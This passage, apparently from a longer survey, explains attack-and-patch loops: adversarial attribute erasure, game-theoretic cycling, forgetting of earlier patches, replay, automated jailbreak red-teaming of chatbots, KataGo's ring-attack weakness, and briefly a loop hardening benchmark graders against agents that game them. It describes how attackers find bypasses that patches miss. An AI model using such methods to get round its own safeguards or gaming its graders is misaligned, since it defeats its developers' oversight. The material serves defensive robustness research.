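INLP's attacker can at least find every bypass of the kind it looks for. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) studies a loop whose attacker missed bypasses of the kind it was looking for.

They trained a neural network to predict whether a tweet's sentiment was positive or negative. Its encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and its classifier predicts sentiment from that list. During training, a separate small network, the in-loop attacker, learned to predict the tweet author's race from the same list. (The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location.) Each training step adjusted the attacker to make its predictions more accurate and adjusted the encoder to make them less accurate. Half the tweet authors belonged to each of two racial groups, so random guessing would be right 50%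 of the time.

The in-loop attacker's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, and the loop seemed to have removed race from the encoder's output. Elazar and Goldberg then kept the encoder fixed and trained an independent attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

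They repeated the experiment with a different task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, and with the tweet author's gender and age as well as race. The table gives an independent attacker's accuracy, in per cent, with and without the loop. The last column gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the independent attacker and the in-loop one.

| Task | Attribute | Independent attacker, no loop | Independent attacker, after the loop | Gap |
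|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 5.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 8.0 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 6.9 |

(The gap in the top row is 5.0 points, although 56.0 minus 49.0 is 7.0. Elazar and Goldberg treat scores below 50% as being as informative as scores above it, since someone could reverse the guesses, so they probably counted 49.0% as 51.0%.)

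The loop did remove something, cutting the attacker's advantage over guessing from 14.5 points to 6.0 for race in the sentiment task. For gender, the advantage dropped only from 10.1 to 8.5, although the in-loop attacker had fallen to around 50% in every case.

The two attackers had the same architecture and the same data, so the size of the search space can't explain the difference. It is more likely that the encoder kept changing while the in-loop attacker trained, and only had to defeat the current version of that attacker, whereas the independent attacker trained on a fixed encoder. Elazar and Goldberg considered another explanation, that the encoder had learned to hide race only in the tweets it trained on. But new attackers trained and tested entirely on those tweets still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy, so the information was present even in the examples the loop had worked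 on.

They also tried to strengthen the in-loop attacker, but none of the variants stopped the leak completely. Larger networks, with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, didn't help with race in the sentiment task. For gender, the largest network worked best, lowering the independent attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, a network of 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but one of 5,000 raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no loop at all. Using several in-loop attackers at once gave equally uneven results. With two, the independent attacker identified race in the sentiment task 57.4% of the time, which was worse than with one. Five lowered this to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn to predict sentiment.

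Kumar and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect leaks. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, an encoder can keep some of the attribute, hold the in-loop attacker to the same accuracy as an encoder that has removed it, and do better on the main task. Training would then favour the encoder that keeps some of the attribute.

They also object to Elazar and Goldberg's measure of failure, arguing that an encoder's output can contain information the main classifier never uses. This objection matters for fairness, where the question is whether race affects a decision, but it matters less for security, because an attacker can train a classifier to use any information the output contains.

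### Removal in a single step

The loop is unnecessary against linear attackers. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, project out the difference between the average embeddings of male-leaning and female-leaning words. This takes one projection, where INLP needed 10 to 15 for the same protection. A nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6% afterwards, compared with 85.0% after INLP.

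INLP seemed to have a side benefit, because distances between the patched embeddings matched human judgements of word similarity better than distances between the original embeddings did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after their single projection, so some of what INLP's extra rounds did had nothing to do with gender.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that data guard an attribute against linear classifiers if and only if every group has the same average. The proof that equal averages are enough rests on the fact that a linear classifier's average error can't be lower than it would be if each example were replaced by its group's average. If all the groups have the same average, the replaced examples are identical, so the classifier can do no better than give the same answer every time.

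The method in *LEACE* makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. With X for the embeddings and Z for the attribute, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the average embedding. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Q is a projection that keeps only the directions in which the rescaled data are correlated with Z. The formula thus subtracts the part of each embedding that is correlated with the attribute. In a test on grammatical categories such as noun and verb, the formula removed 17 dimensions from the internal representations of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the category better than by guessing.

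Even against linear attackers, this guarantee covers only the data that the developer used to calculate the formula. A linear classifier scores at chance on those data by construction. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this result is no evidence about new data.

They also show that information can remain inside subgroups. In their example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train programs to detect a collapsed lung, but it doesn't want to reveal which patients have had a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. After LEACE, an attack on the embeddings identified these patients less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so a common privacy audit would have found nothing wrong. But an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

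He and colleagues prove that such a conflict is unavoidable. Let m₁ be the average embedding of patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ the average of those without. Suppose a linear attacker could learn nothing about tubes from the embeddings of patients with the same diagnosis. If a share a of the patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, and a share b of those without tubes do, the average embeddings of the tube and no-tube groups differ by (a − b)(m₁ − m₀). Tubes treat the condition, so a and b are different. The two averages can therefore be equal only if m₁ and m₀ are equal, and then no linear classifier could detect a collapsed lung. The hospital can block linear attacks across all patients or within each diagnosis, but it can't do both and still share useful embeddings.

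### Nonlinear attackers

An obvious response to the 85.0% result is to put a nonlinear attacker inside the loop. Iskander and colleagues trained a small neural network f in each round and moved every embedding towards the boundary where the network can't decide between male and female:

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the embedding. If f is linear, the formula becomes the projection in INLP. On the GloVe embeddings, this loop reduced the accuracy of an independent nonlinear attacker to 69.9%, which is still well above chance, compared with 94.4% after INLP. In a separate test on tweets, a measure of unfairness stopped improving after the early rounds, while accuracy on the main task continued to fall slowly. Using larger networks in the loop helped little.

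The proof that INLP must end also doesn't apply to the nonlinear loop. INLP can run for only a limited number of rounds because it reduces the rank of the data as it goes. Iskander and colleagues' method doesn't reduce the rank, which they count as an advantage because it preserves more of the other information.

Another approach transforms the embeddings with a fixed nonlinear function, called a kernel, and then removes the attribute linearly from the result. This protects only against attackers who use much the same function. When Iskander and colleagues tested one such method, their nonlinear attacker still identified gender 96.2% of the time.

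*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described the general problem as largely open, and results have improved since. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) repeatedly adjusted the embeddings to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the embeddings and the attribute are independent, rather than training against a particular attacker. They continued until the most accurate of several nonlinear attackers was close to chance, whereas the best earlier methods had stopped 8 to 14 points short. The attackers' accuracy determined when to stop but didn't guide the adjustments.

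The resulting loss of utility depends on the model and on what the developer knows about the main task. Removing gender from a DeepSeek language model's embeddings of short biographies only slightly reduced accuracy at predicting profession when the method also had the profession labels, but the loss was greater without them. The measure of dependence is also estimated from a sample, and Akbari and colleagues found that the trade-off got worse when the sample was unrepresentative.

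*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the rest of the data, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the embeddings could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and a developer who can't detect the attribute is unlikely to be able to delete it.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, identify conditions under which removal would be complete. They train an encoder to produce a new version of each embedding, and a decoder to rebuild the original from the new version plus the attribute. If the new version is statistically independent of the attribute, no attacker can recover the attribute from it. If the decoder can also rebuild the original perfectly, nothing else has been lost. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else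 worth keeping, which is rarely true of gender and profession. They also say that training on a limited sample isn't guaranteed to meet the conditions, so they test how close a trained encoder comes by measuring dependence on held-out data and training nonlinear attackers against it.

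## Why a loop can go round in circles

Iterative nullspace projection keeps old bypasses closed because each new projection leaves the earlier ones in place. Most patches lack this property. When a developer fine-tunes a chatbot to resist the newest jailbreak, the training changes the same weights that earlier patches changed, so an old jailbreak may start working again. A loop is cycling if the system keeps changing without settling and old weaknesses return. This can happen because the attacker and developer each respond only to the other's last move, or because the model loses earlier patches as it learns new ones.

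### Matching pennies

In game theory, the loop is a game between an attacker and a defender. The game is zero-sum if one player loses whatever the other gains. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The defender wins if the coins match, and the attacker wins if they differ. Heads and tails could stand for two jailbreaks, where patching either one leaves the model open to the other.

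Suppose the defender shows tails and the attacker shows heads. The defender does best by switching to heads. The attacker then switches to tails, the defender follows, and the attacker goes back to heads. After two rounds the players are back where they began, even though each move was the best response to the one before. Each of the defender's patches blocked the current attack but reopened the previous bypass.

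A pure strategy is a single fixed choice. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in matching pennies, because the loser could always win by switching. A mixed strategy picks at random with set probabilities. If both players show heads half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* extended the idea to games with any number of players.

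### Averaging over past moves

Players can find the equilibrium of matching pennies by considering all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the last one. In the method now known as fictitious play, each player counts how often the opponent has made each choice so far and picks the best response to those frequencies. George Brown published the method in 1951, after studying procedures for solving games in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), a report for the RAND Corporation.

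Suppose the attacker moves first and both players choose heads when the counts are tied. The first twelve moves are then:

- Attacker: H T T T H H H T T T H H
- Defender: H H T T T H H H T T T H

Each player has shown heads six times out of twelve, which is the equilibrium mixture. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the players in Brown's process took turns updating, whereas in modern versions they usually update at the same time. The players in an attack-and-patch loop also take turns.

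Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges to the equilibrium value of any finite zero-sum game, whether the players move at the same time or take turns. Her proof works up from smaller games to larger ones. If every choice is a best response at some point during a long stretch of play, the choices' accumulated scores can't have drifted far apart. If at least one choice never is, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds. In both cases, the distance from equilibrium, averaged over all the rounds, shrinks towards zero.

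This helps a developer less than it seems to, because the moves keep changing even as their frequencies settle, and a developer normally releases only the latest version of a model. To play the mixture, the developer would have to pick one of its past versions at random for each conversation. An attacker who could retry would soon meet a version that was open to the attack. Averaging also makes a player predictable. The textbook section *Approximating the Solution* describes a game in which an opponent who foresees the averaging player's next move wins twice as much as at equilibrium.

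Convergence can also be extremely slow. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, measured the distance from equilibrium as the total the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game in which this distance shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k) after t rounds. With k = 4, each player has only 20 choices, but reducing the distance to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, which is more than anyone runs in red-teaming.

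### A classifier that never settles

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so a loop that produces one model at a time cannot settle. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that a loop can also fail to settle when a pure equilibrium exists that would make the model robust.

They studied a linear classifier that sorts examples into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of the weighted sum w·x. Each example x is a list of numbers called features. Feature i has an average of μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and the features are independent within each class. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the perturbation budget. A feature is robust if its average is further from zero than ε. Otherwise it is non-robust, and the attacker can move the two class averages to zero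 or make them swap signs.

In each round, the attacker finds the change that does the most damage to the latest classifier. For a linear classifier this has a simple formula,

δ = −y ε sign(w)

which moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that hurts. The developer then trains the best possible classifier on the altered examples alone.

Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.3. The first classifier gives the feature a positive weight because higher values point to class +1. The attacker subtracts 0.3 in class +1 and adds 0.3 in class −1, so the averages become −0.2 and 0.2. Higher values now point to class −1, and the classifier retrained on these altered examples gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original examples the other way, which raises the class +1 average to 0.4. The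 next classifier gives the feature a positive weight again, the attacker shifts the class +1 average back to −0.2, and the cycle repeats. A robust feature with an average of 1 would only move between 0.7 and 1.3, so its weight would stay positive.

Balcan and colleagues prove this for every non-robust feature. If the weight is positive after one round, it is zero or negative after the next, and if it is negative, it is then zero or positive. Since the weight could in principle reach zero and stay there, they need further conditions to show that the loop never settles:

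- The data have one robust feature, which matches the true label with a fixed probability, and many non-robust features that are each weakly informative.
- The budget is more than twice the average of every non-robust feature, and their variances are bounded.
- There are enough non-robust features, and the training penalises large weights strongly enough.

The example above meets the budget condition, because 0.3 is more than twice 0.1. The attack moves the feature's average from 0.1 to −0.2, which is further from zero, so the feature becomes more informative, with its meaning reversed. Under these conditions, the non-robust features always keep a substantial share of the total weight, and their weight changes sign every round.

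The game still has an equilibrium. In it, the attacker shifts the feature by 0.1 instead of 0.3, which brings the feature's average to zero in both classes. The feature then carries no useful information, so the best classifier gives it a weight of zero, and the attacker can't gain by shifting it further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. The alternating loop doesn't reach an equilibrium because its attacker always uses the full budget.

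Averaging would help here too. If two-thirds of the training examples came from rounds with an attacked average of −0.2 and one-third from rounds with 0.4, the overall average would be zero. A classifier with only this feature would do best to give it no weight.

The developer can also skip the loop. Because the worst attack on any linear classifier has a known formula, the developer can put the formula into the training objective and choose the weights that minimise

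E[max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where E is the average over the data and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The term ε Σ|wᵢ| is the damage that the attacker would do to this particular classifier. In the example, a positive weight w on the feature earns 0.1w on average and costs 0.3w, so any weight other than zero loses. Balcan and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier ignores all non-robust features. The loop asks which classifier would have beaten the last attack, whereas this method compares classifiers by how each would fare against its own worst attack.

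One experiment compared a classifier from the loop with a one-shot classifier on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. The classifier from the loop labelled every unaltered example correctly, but an attacker could make it mislabel any of them. The one-shot classifier was right 70% of the time with or without an attack.

### Small steps and deep networks

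The theorem assumes that the developer trains each classifier to the optimum before the attacker moves again. Balcan and colleagues varied the amount of training between attacks in an experiment with handwritten zeros and ones. When they adjusted the weights only once per attack, the loop was about as robust as the one-shot method. A second adjustment cut its accuracy under attack by 10 percentage points, and a third by almost 20.

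The single-step result makes sense mathematically because the gradient of the error on the attacked examples equals that of the one-shot objective, except where a weight is exactly zero. In each round, a positive weight on a non-robust feature therefore falls a little and a negative one rises, so with small steps the weight hovers around zero. With more steps per attack, it can cross zero and grow in the opposite direction.

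Adversarial training of deep image classifiers usually takes one small step per batch of attacks, so it should be less prone to this kind of cycling. The theorem's case is closer to a company that collects a month of red-team findings, fine-tunes the model until it resists them all, and only then attacks again. Neither process matches the theorem exactly, because deep networks have no formula for the worst attack and both sides find only approximate best responses. Small steps can also lead to cycling. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Mertikopoulos and colleagues that players who use a common family of gradual learning rules can circle around an equilibrium forever.

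Unlike the defender in matching pennies, a chatbot sees the attacker's move before it replies. A defender who sees the coin first can match it every time, so a single model could in principle resist every attack without mixing. *MAGIC* (2026) models this as a game in which the attacker moves first, and an equilibrium requires the best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that the defender in a similar game is safe at equilibrium. The proof relies on a scoring rule that gives zero for a plain refusal and less for an unsafe answer, so the defender can always avoid a negative score by refusing. The paper says that training is unlikely to reach the exact equilibrium. A patch made from a few thousand prompts does not control the replies to all other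 prompts, and the next patch may change them again.

The attack success rate inside the loop rises and falls whether the two sides are cycling or making progress, so it can't be used to tell which is happening. A better test is to save the attacker and the defender after each round and play every attacker against every defender. Wallace and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment with the training method behind GPT-Red. The success rate moved in waves, as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on. But both sides were still making progress. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every saved defender, old or new, and the defenders became steadily more robust on separate tests.

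### Forgetting earlier patches

A model can lose an old patch through catastrophic forgetting, even when it could resist both the old and new attacks. Fine-tuning on the newest attack reduces error on the new examples without rewarding the model for keeping its old behaviour. Training will therefore change weights that helped against an earlier attack if those weights are useful for the new task.

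Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured this on an image classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They first trained it against noise with a limit on the total change to the picture. Then they patched it in turn against slight warping, noise with a limit on the change to each pixel, and changes of colour. Each patch was ten passes through the training pictures, altered only by the newest attack. The table gives the percentage of test pictures the classifier still labelled correctly. The last column counts a picture only if the classifier got it right under all four attacks.

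| Stage | No attack | Total noise | Warping | Per-pixel noise | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on total noise | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| After patch for warping | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| After patch for per-pixel noise | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| After patch for colour | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

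The patch for warping raised accuracy under that attack from 2.1% to 54.5%, but two patches later that gain was nearly gone. An attacker who could choose among all four methods could have fooled the final classifier almost as easily as the first, but a developer who tested only the newest attack each time would have seen three successful patches in a row. Forgetting also depended on how similar the attacks were. Accuracy under total noise fell after the patch for warping, then recovered after the patch for per-pixel noise, which is more like total noise.

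Evidence from language models is much weaker. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines "defense adversarial forgetting" as the rise in success rate when attacks that succeeded in an earlier round are replayed against the current model. The rise is measured from the attacks' original success rate, before the patch, so the measure misses a patch that worked and then wore off. By the same standard, the image classifier didn't forget its patch for warping, because its final accuracy of 3.9% is above the original 2.1%. A better baseline would be the lowest success rate reached since the patch.

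A small public experiment, *REDKWEEN Loop Results*, gives direct but weak evidence of forgetting. A language model with a billion weights attacked one with eight billion for ten rounds, always with the same forbidden request, and the larger model trained on refusals to the attacks that worked. When the experimenter played all the saved attackers against all the saved defenders, the most-patched defender did worst. It failed against five attacks in a hundred, compared with one in a hundred for the unpatched model, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

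Other loops show no sign of cycling. *CHASE* (2026) ran three rounds on a language model and tested each version against five attacks held out of training. The average harmfulness score fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.162 and then 0.115. Three rounds may be too few for old weaknesses to return, and attacks written by one language model may be more alike than warping and noise are.

### Replaying old attacks

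The obvious remedy is to include old attacks in the training for each new patch. Dai and colleagues tried several ways to do this with the same four attacks. One method uses a single known attack for each batch of pictures, and more often picks the attacks that cause more errors. Another method, which needs more computation, tries every known attack on every picture and trains on the worst. The table compares the classifiers after the last patch.

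| Training for each patch | Hours for three patches | No attack | Warping | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 7.5 | 90.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| One known attack per batch | 7.0 | 86.6 | 44.8 | 29.4 |
| Worst known attack for each picture | 18.1 | 83.6 | 57.5 | 36.0 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 9.7 | 87.6 | 58.5 | 34.9 |

Replay with one attack per batch took no longer than training on the newest attack alone and was far more effective, but accuracy on unaltered pictures was about four percentage points lower.

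The last row adds a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's output scores. Dai and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the difference in error between two attacks is at most a multiple of the distances they move these scores. A network whose outputs barely move under one attack should therefore lose less accuracy when training switches to another. The penalty also applied to the initial training, which took 17.2 hours instead of 8.7. Training a new classifier against the worst of all four attacks took 61 hours, and that classifier got 37.4% of pictures right under all four. On two other sets of pictures, training from scratch gave better results than patching.

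These classifiers could replay a whole method of attack, because a program generates fresh examples of it whenever needed. A chatbot developer mostly has a list of old prompts, which grows with every round. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has a language model attack itself and revisit the prompts it found hardest to resist. Yu and colleagues use a more elaborate system. Each stored attack has a count of successes s and failures f, and its estimated chance of working is

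(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack starts with one success and no failures, which gives an estimated success rate of two-thirds. Both counts shrink by a tenth each round, so older results matter less. For each attack, the program draws a random success rate from the range its counts make plausible, then replays the attacks with the highest draws. This favours attacks known to work, but also retests some that the loop hasn't tried recently.

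To limit the size of the pool, the program deletes an attack once its estimate falls below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than two. Under the default settings, a new attack that fails on its first replay has an estimate of 0.49 and stays. If it fails again in the next round, the estimate drops to 0.38 and the program deletes it. If a later patch made that attack work again, the attacker would have to find it again.

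Yu and colleagues also played their saved attackers against their saved defenders. No defender failed against more than 1.88% of the attacks from any earlier round, so the old patches still worked. Replay may not be the only reason, because the method also rewards the attacker for variety. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) does not store attacks. It trains the new version of an image classifier to match the old version's outputs on pictures near the current ones, which preserves some of the earlier training.

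Replay protects against attacks that have already appeared in the loop. In experiments with programs that play the board game Go, it prevented cycling, but new attacks still succeeded. Yu and colleagues trained a model that resisted old attackers almost completely, but the multi-turn attacker X-Teaming succeeded on 79.1% of harmful requests when it had ten attempts at each.

### Keeping a population of opponents

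An attacker that trains against a single defender may settle on one trick, and the defender then learns to resist only that trick. Wallace and colleagues saw this in early experiments. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses pushed the attacker to vary its methods. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that broke one often failed against the others.

Yu and colleagues kept the attacker's attacks varied by sorting them into 120 types, each combining one of 12 categories of harm with one of 10 styles, and rewarding the attacker for succeeding with types it had rarely used. After 300 training steps, its attacks succeeded 67.7% of the time on average against four models it had never trained against. The attacker from *MAGIC*, which had no such reward, succeeded 14.3% of the time, less than half as often as an untrained attacker.

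Double-oracle methods keep populations on both sides and combine them using game theory. The procedure has four steps:

1. Play every saved attacker against every saved defender and record the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small zero-sum game and calculate its equilibrium, which gives each side a mixture of its saved strategies.
3. Train a new attacker to do as well as possible against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
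4. Add both to the populations and repeat, stopping when neither newcomer improves on the current mixture.

Suppose both populations in matching pennies start with heads only. The attacker adds tails, which beats the defender's heads, and the defender then adds tails too. The table now contains the whole game. Its equilibrium is half heads and half tails, and neither side can add anything better. In any finite game, the procedure must eventually reach a point where neither side can add a better strategy, because the number of strategies is finite.

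*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applied this approach to language models, adding a measure of variety in meaning to keep new attackers from repeating old ones. The guarantee is much weaker for language models. Training finds only an approximate best response, so the procedure may stop because the new attacker was trained badly, and there are far too many possible models to exhaust. The computation also grows quickly, since ten saved models on each side require a hundred match-ups, and a hundred on each side require ten thousand. The resulting defence is a mixture of models, so the developer must either keep many of them running or train a single model to replace them.

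## Whether a patch covers more than the attack it was made from

There are far too many possible prompts to patch one at a time. A loop can therefore finish only if each patch blocks all the bypasses that depend on the same weakness, and if there are few enough weaknesses. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot to refuse to write a bomb recipe into a novel hopes that it will also refuse to write one into a play.

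Researchers have tested this in two long loops. In one, a program that plays the board game Go still lost to variations on the original trick after nine rounds. In the other, a language model repaired the programs that grade AI agents, and on one benchmark its patches stopped every test attack by two stronger models.

### A blind spot in Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to check where those moves lead. More search steps per move make it stronger, and about 64 are enough for it to play better than people do.

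In 2023, Wang and colleagues published an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 search steps per move, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as a human amateur almost always would, but it rates the ring as safe until it is too late to make the capture.

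KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested a cause. A group is safer when it has more empty points around it. The network may count these points by working along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would keep going round and count the same points several times. This method works for more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

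If this is right, all ring attacks have one cause, and a patch that corrected the counting would stop them all. A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described a worse possibility, "a huge field of miscalibrations", where a new attacker can find another exploit no matter how many the developer fixes.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to patch the weakness in KataGo. They chose Go because it should be an easy case. KataGo plays far better than any person, and an attacker can only make legal moves. A perfect player would also beat both ordinary opponents and attackers, so making a program robust needn't make it play worse.

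From December 2022, KataGo's developer started about one in 1,250 of its self-play training games from a hand-made position based on the ring attack. The developer later raised the share to a few in a thousand, as online players found other kinds of ring. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%, but it rose to 92% after Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker against the patched program, using 8% as much computing as the defence had taken. The fine-tuned attacker still used a ring, slightly altered. Extra search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. One fine-tuned attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, and 27% when it used 65,536.

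Another attacker, which started from an early version that had not yet learned the ring trick, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules forbade the natural reply, capturing one back, because that would repeat an earlier board position. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

In February 2024, the developer added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 steps had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another ring attacker, which made larger, more elongated rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 steps and 56% at 65,536. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is a day's work for one data-centre chip), compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training.

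### Nine rounds

Hand-made positions cover only the rings somebody has thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the loop, starting from the original attacker and the unpatched KataGo it had beaten. In each patch step, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to maintain its ordinary play. The step ended when KataGo's win rate against the attacker stopped rising. In each attack step, the attacker trained against a frozen copy of the patched KataGo until it was winning most games at a chosen amount of search or had used up its allotted compute. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

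Every saved attacker then played every saved version of KataGo. With at least 16 search steps per move, each version usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so the loop was not cycling through the same weaknesses. Games from every previous round had stayed in the training data, which served as an unplanned form of replay. Most attackers also beat the version they had trained against and all the earlier versions.

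The loop ended with an attack step, so no patch used the final attacker's games. Tseng and colleagues also trained two independent attackers against the final patched program, without access to any intermediate version. The table shows how often each attacker won. The last column gives the compute used to train each attacker, including the earlier attackers it was built from, as a share of the compute used to train the patched program.

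| Attacker | Wins at 512 steps | Wins at 4,096 steps | Wins at 65,536 steps | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final attacker of the loop | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Independent, from an early attacker that used no rings | 81% | 4% | – | under 5% |
| Independent, from the original ring attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

All of these attackers won by capturing a ring, including the one that started from a version without the trick. Every attacker during the nine rounds also won this way. Their rings differed in size and position, but most of all in the group inside, which was very large in the second round and almost as small as possible in the ninth. The first independent attacker left many of its own stones open to capture on the next move. Capturing any of them would have saved KataGo's ring, but KataGo connected two parts of the ring instead and lost all of it.

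People hardly notice the differences between these ring attacks. According to Tseng and colleagues, someone who knows how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat the rest. Each patch, however, taught KataGo to handle a much narrower set.

### What the Go patches improved

The patches still gave some protection against attacks other than the ones they were made from. Both independent attackers did badly once the patched KataGo had 4,096 search steps. With that much search, the unpatched program had lost 97% of its games to the original attacker, and even with ten million steps it had lost 72%.

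Longer training might have changed the result for the independent attackers. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly learned to win against deep search, so Tseng and colleagues don't treat the 4% as a limit. At low search, the nine rounds don't seem to have increased the compute needed for an attack. The first independent attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 steps after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker learned to beat the unpatched program.

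The loop also made KataGo weaker at ordinary play. With equal search, the unpatched version won 66% of games against the final patched one.

All nine patches took 282 GPU-days, while the attack steps took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that faster ways of finding attacks would let KataGo train against many more of them, and that a large enough collection might protect it against the whole class. A finite number of patches would then be enough, but their results give no estimate of how many.

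Another possible remedy is a different kind of network. KataGo's developer suspected that its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but a fine-tuned ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 search steps. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program trained that way meets only opponents that play the way it does.

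Later work has reported better results from a weaker test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers on games between strong human players. They had it play 720 games against the original attacker, all from positions that already contained a ring. The attacker succeeded in 24% of them, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's early patches had also looked successful until someone trained a new attacker against them. KataGo has since moved to larger networks, the latest in April 2026, but there are no tests of them against new ring attackers in its public update log.

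One patch in this line of work covered a whole class of attacks. Before the ring attack, the same researchers had found a simpler attack that depended on KataGo passing its turn. According to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they blocked it with a fixed rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own territory. The rule restricts the pass itself, so it applies however the attacker tries to induce one. A similar rule for rings would have to correct the network's estimate of which groups are safe, and nobody can identify the weights responsible for that estimate.

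### The hacker-fixer loop

Fixing ordinary program code is more like adding the rule about passing. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applied an attack-and-patch loop to the programs that grade AI agents.

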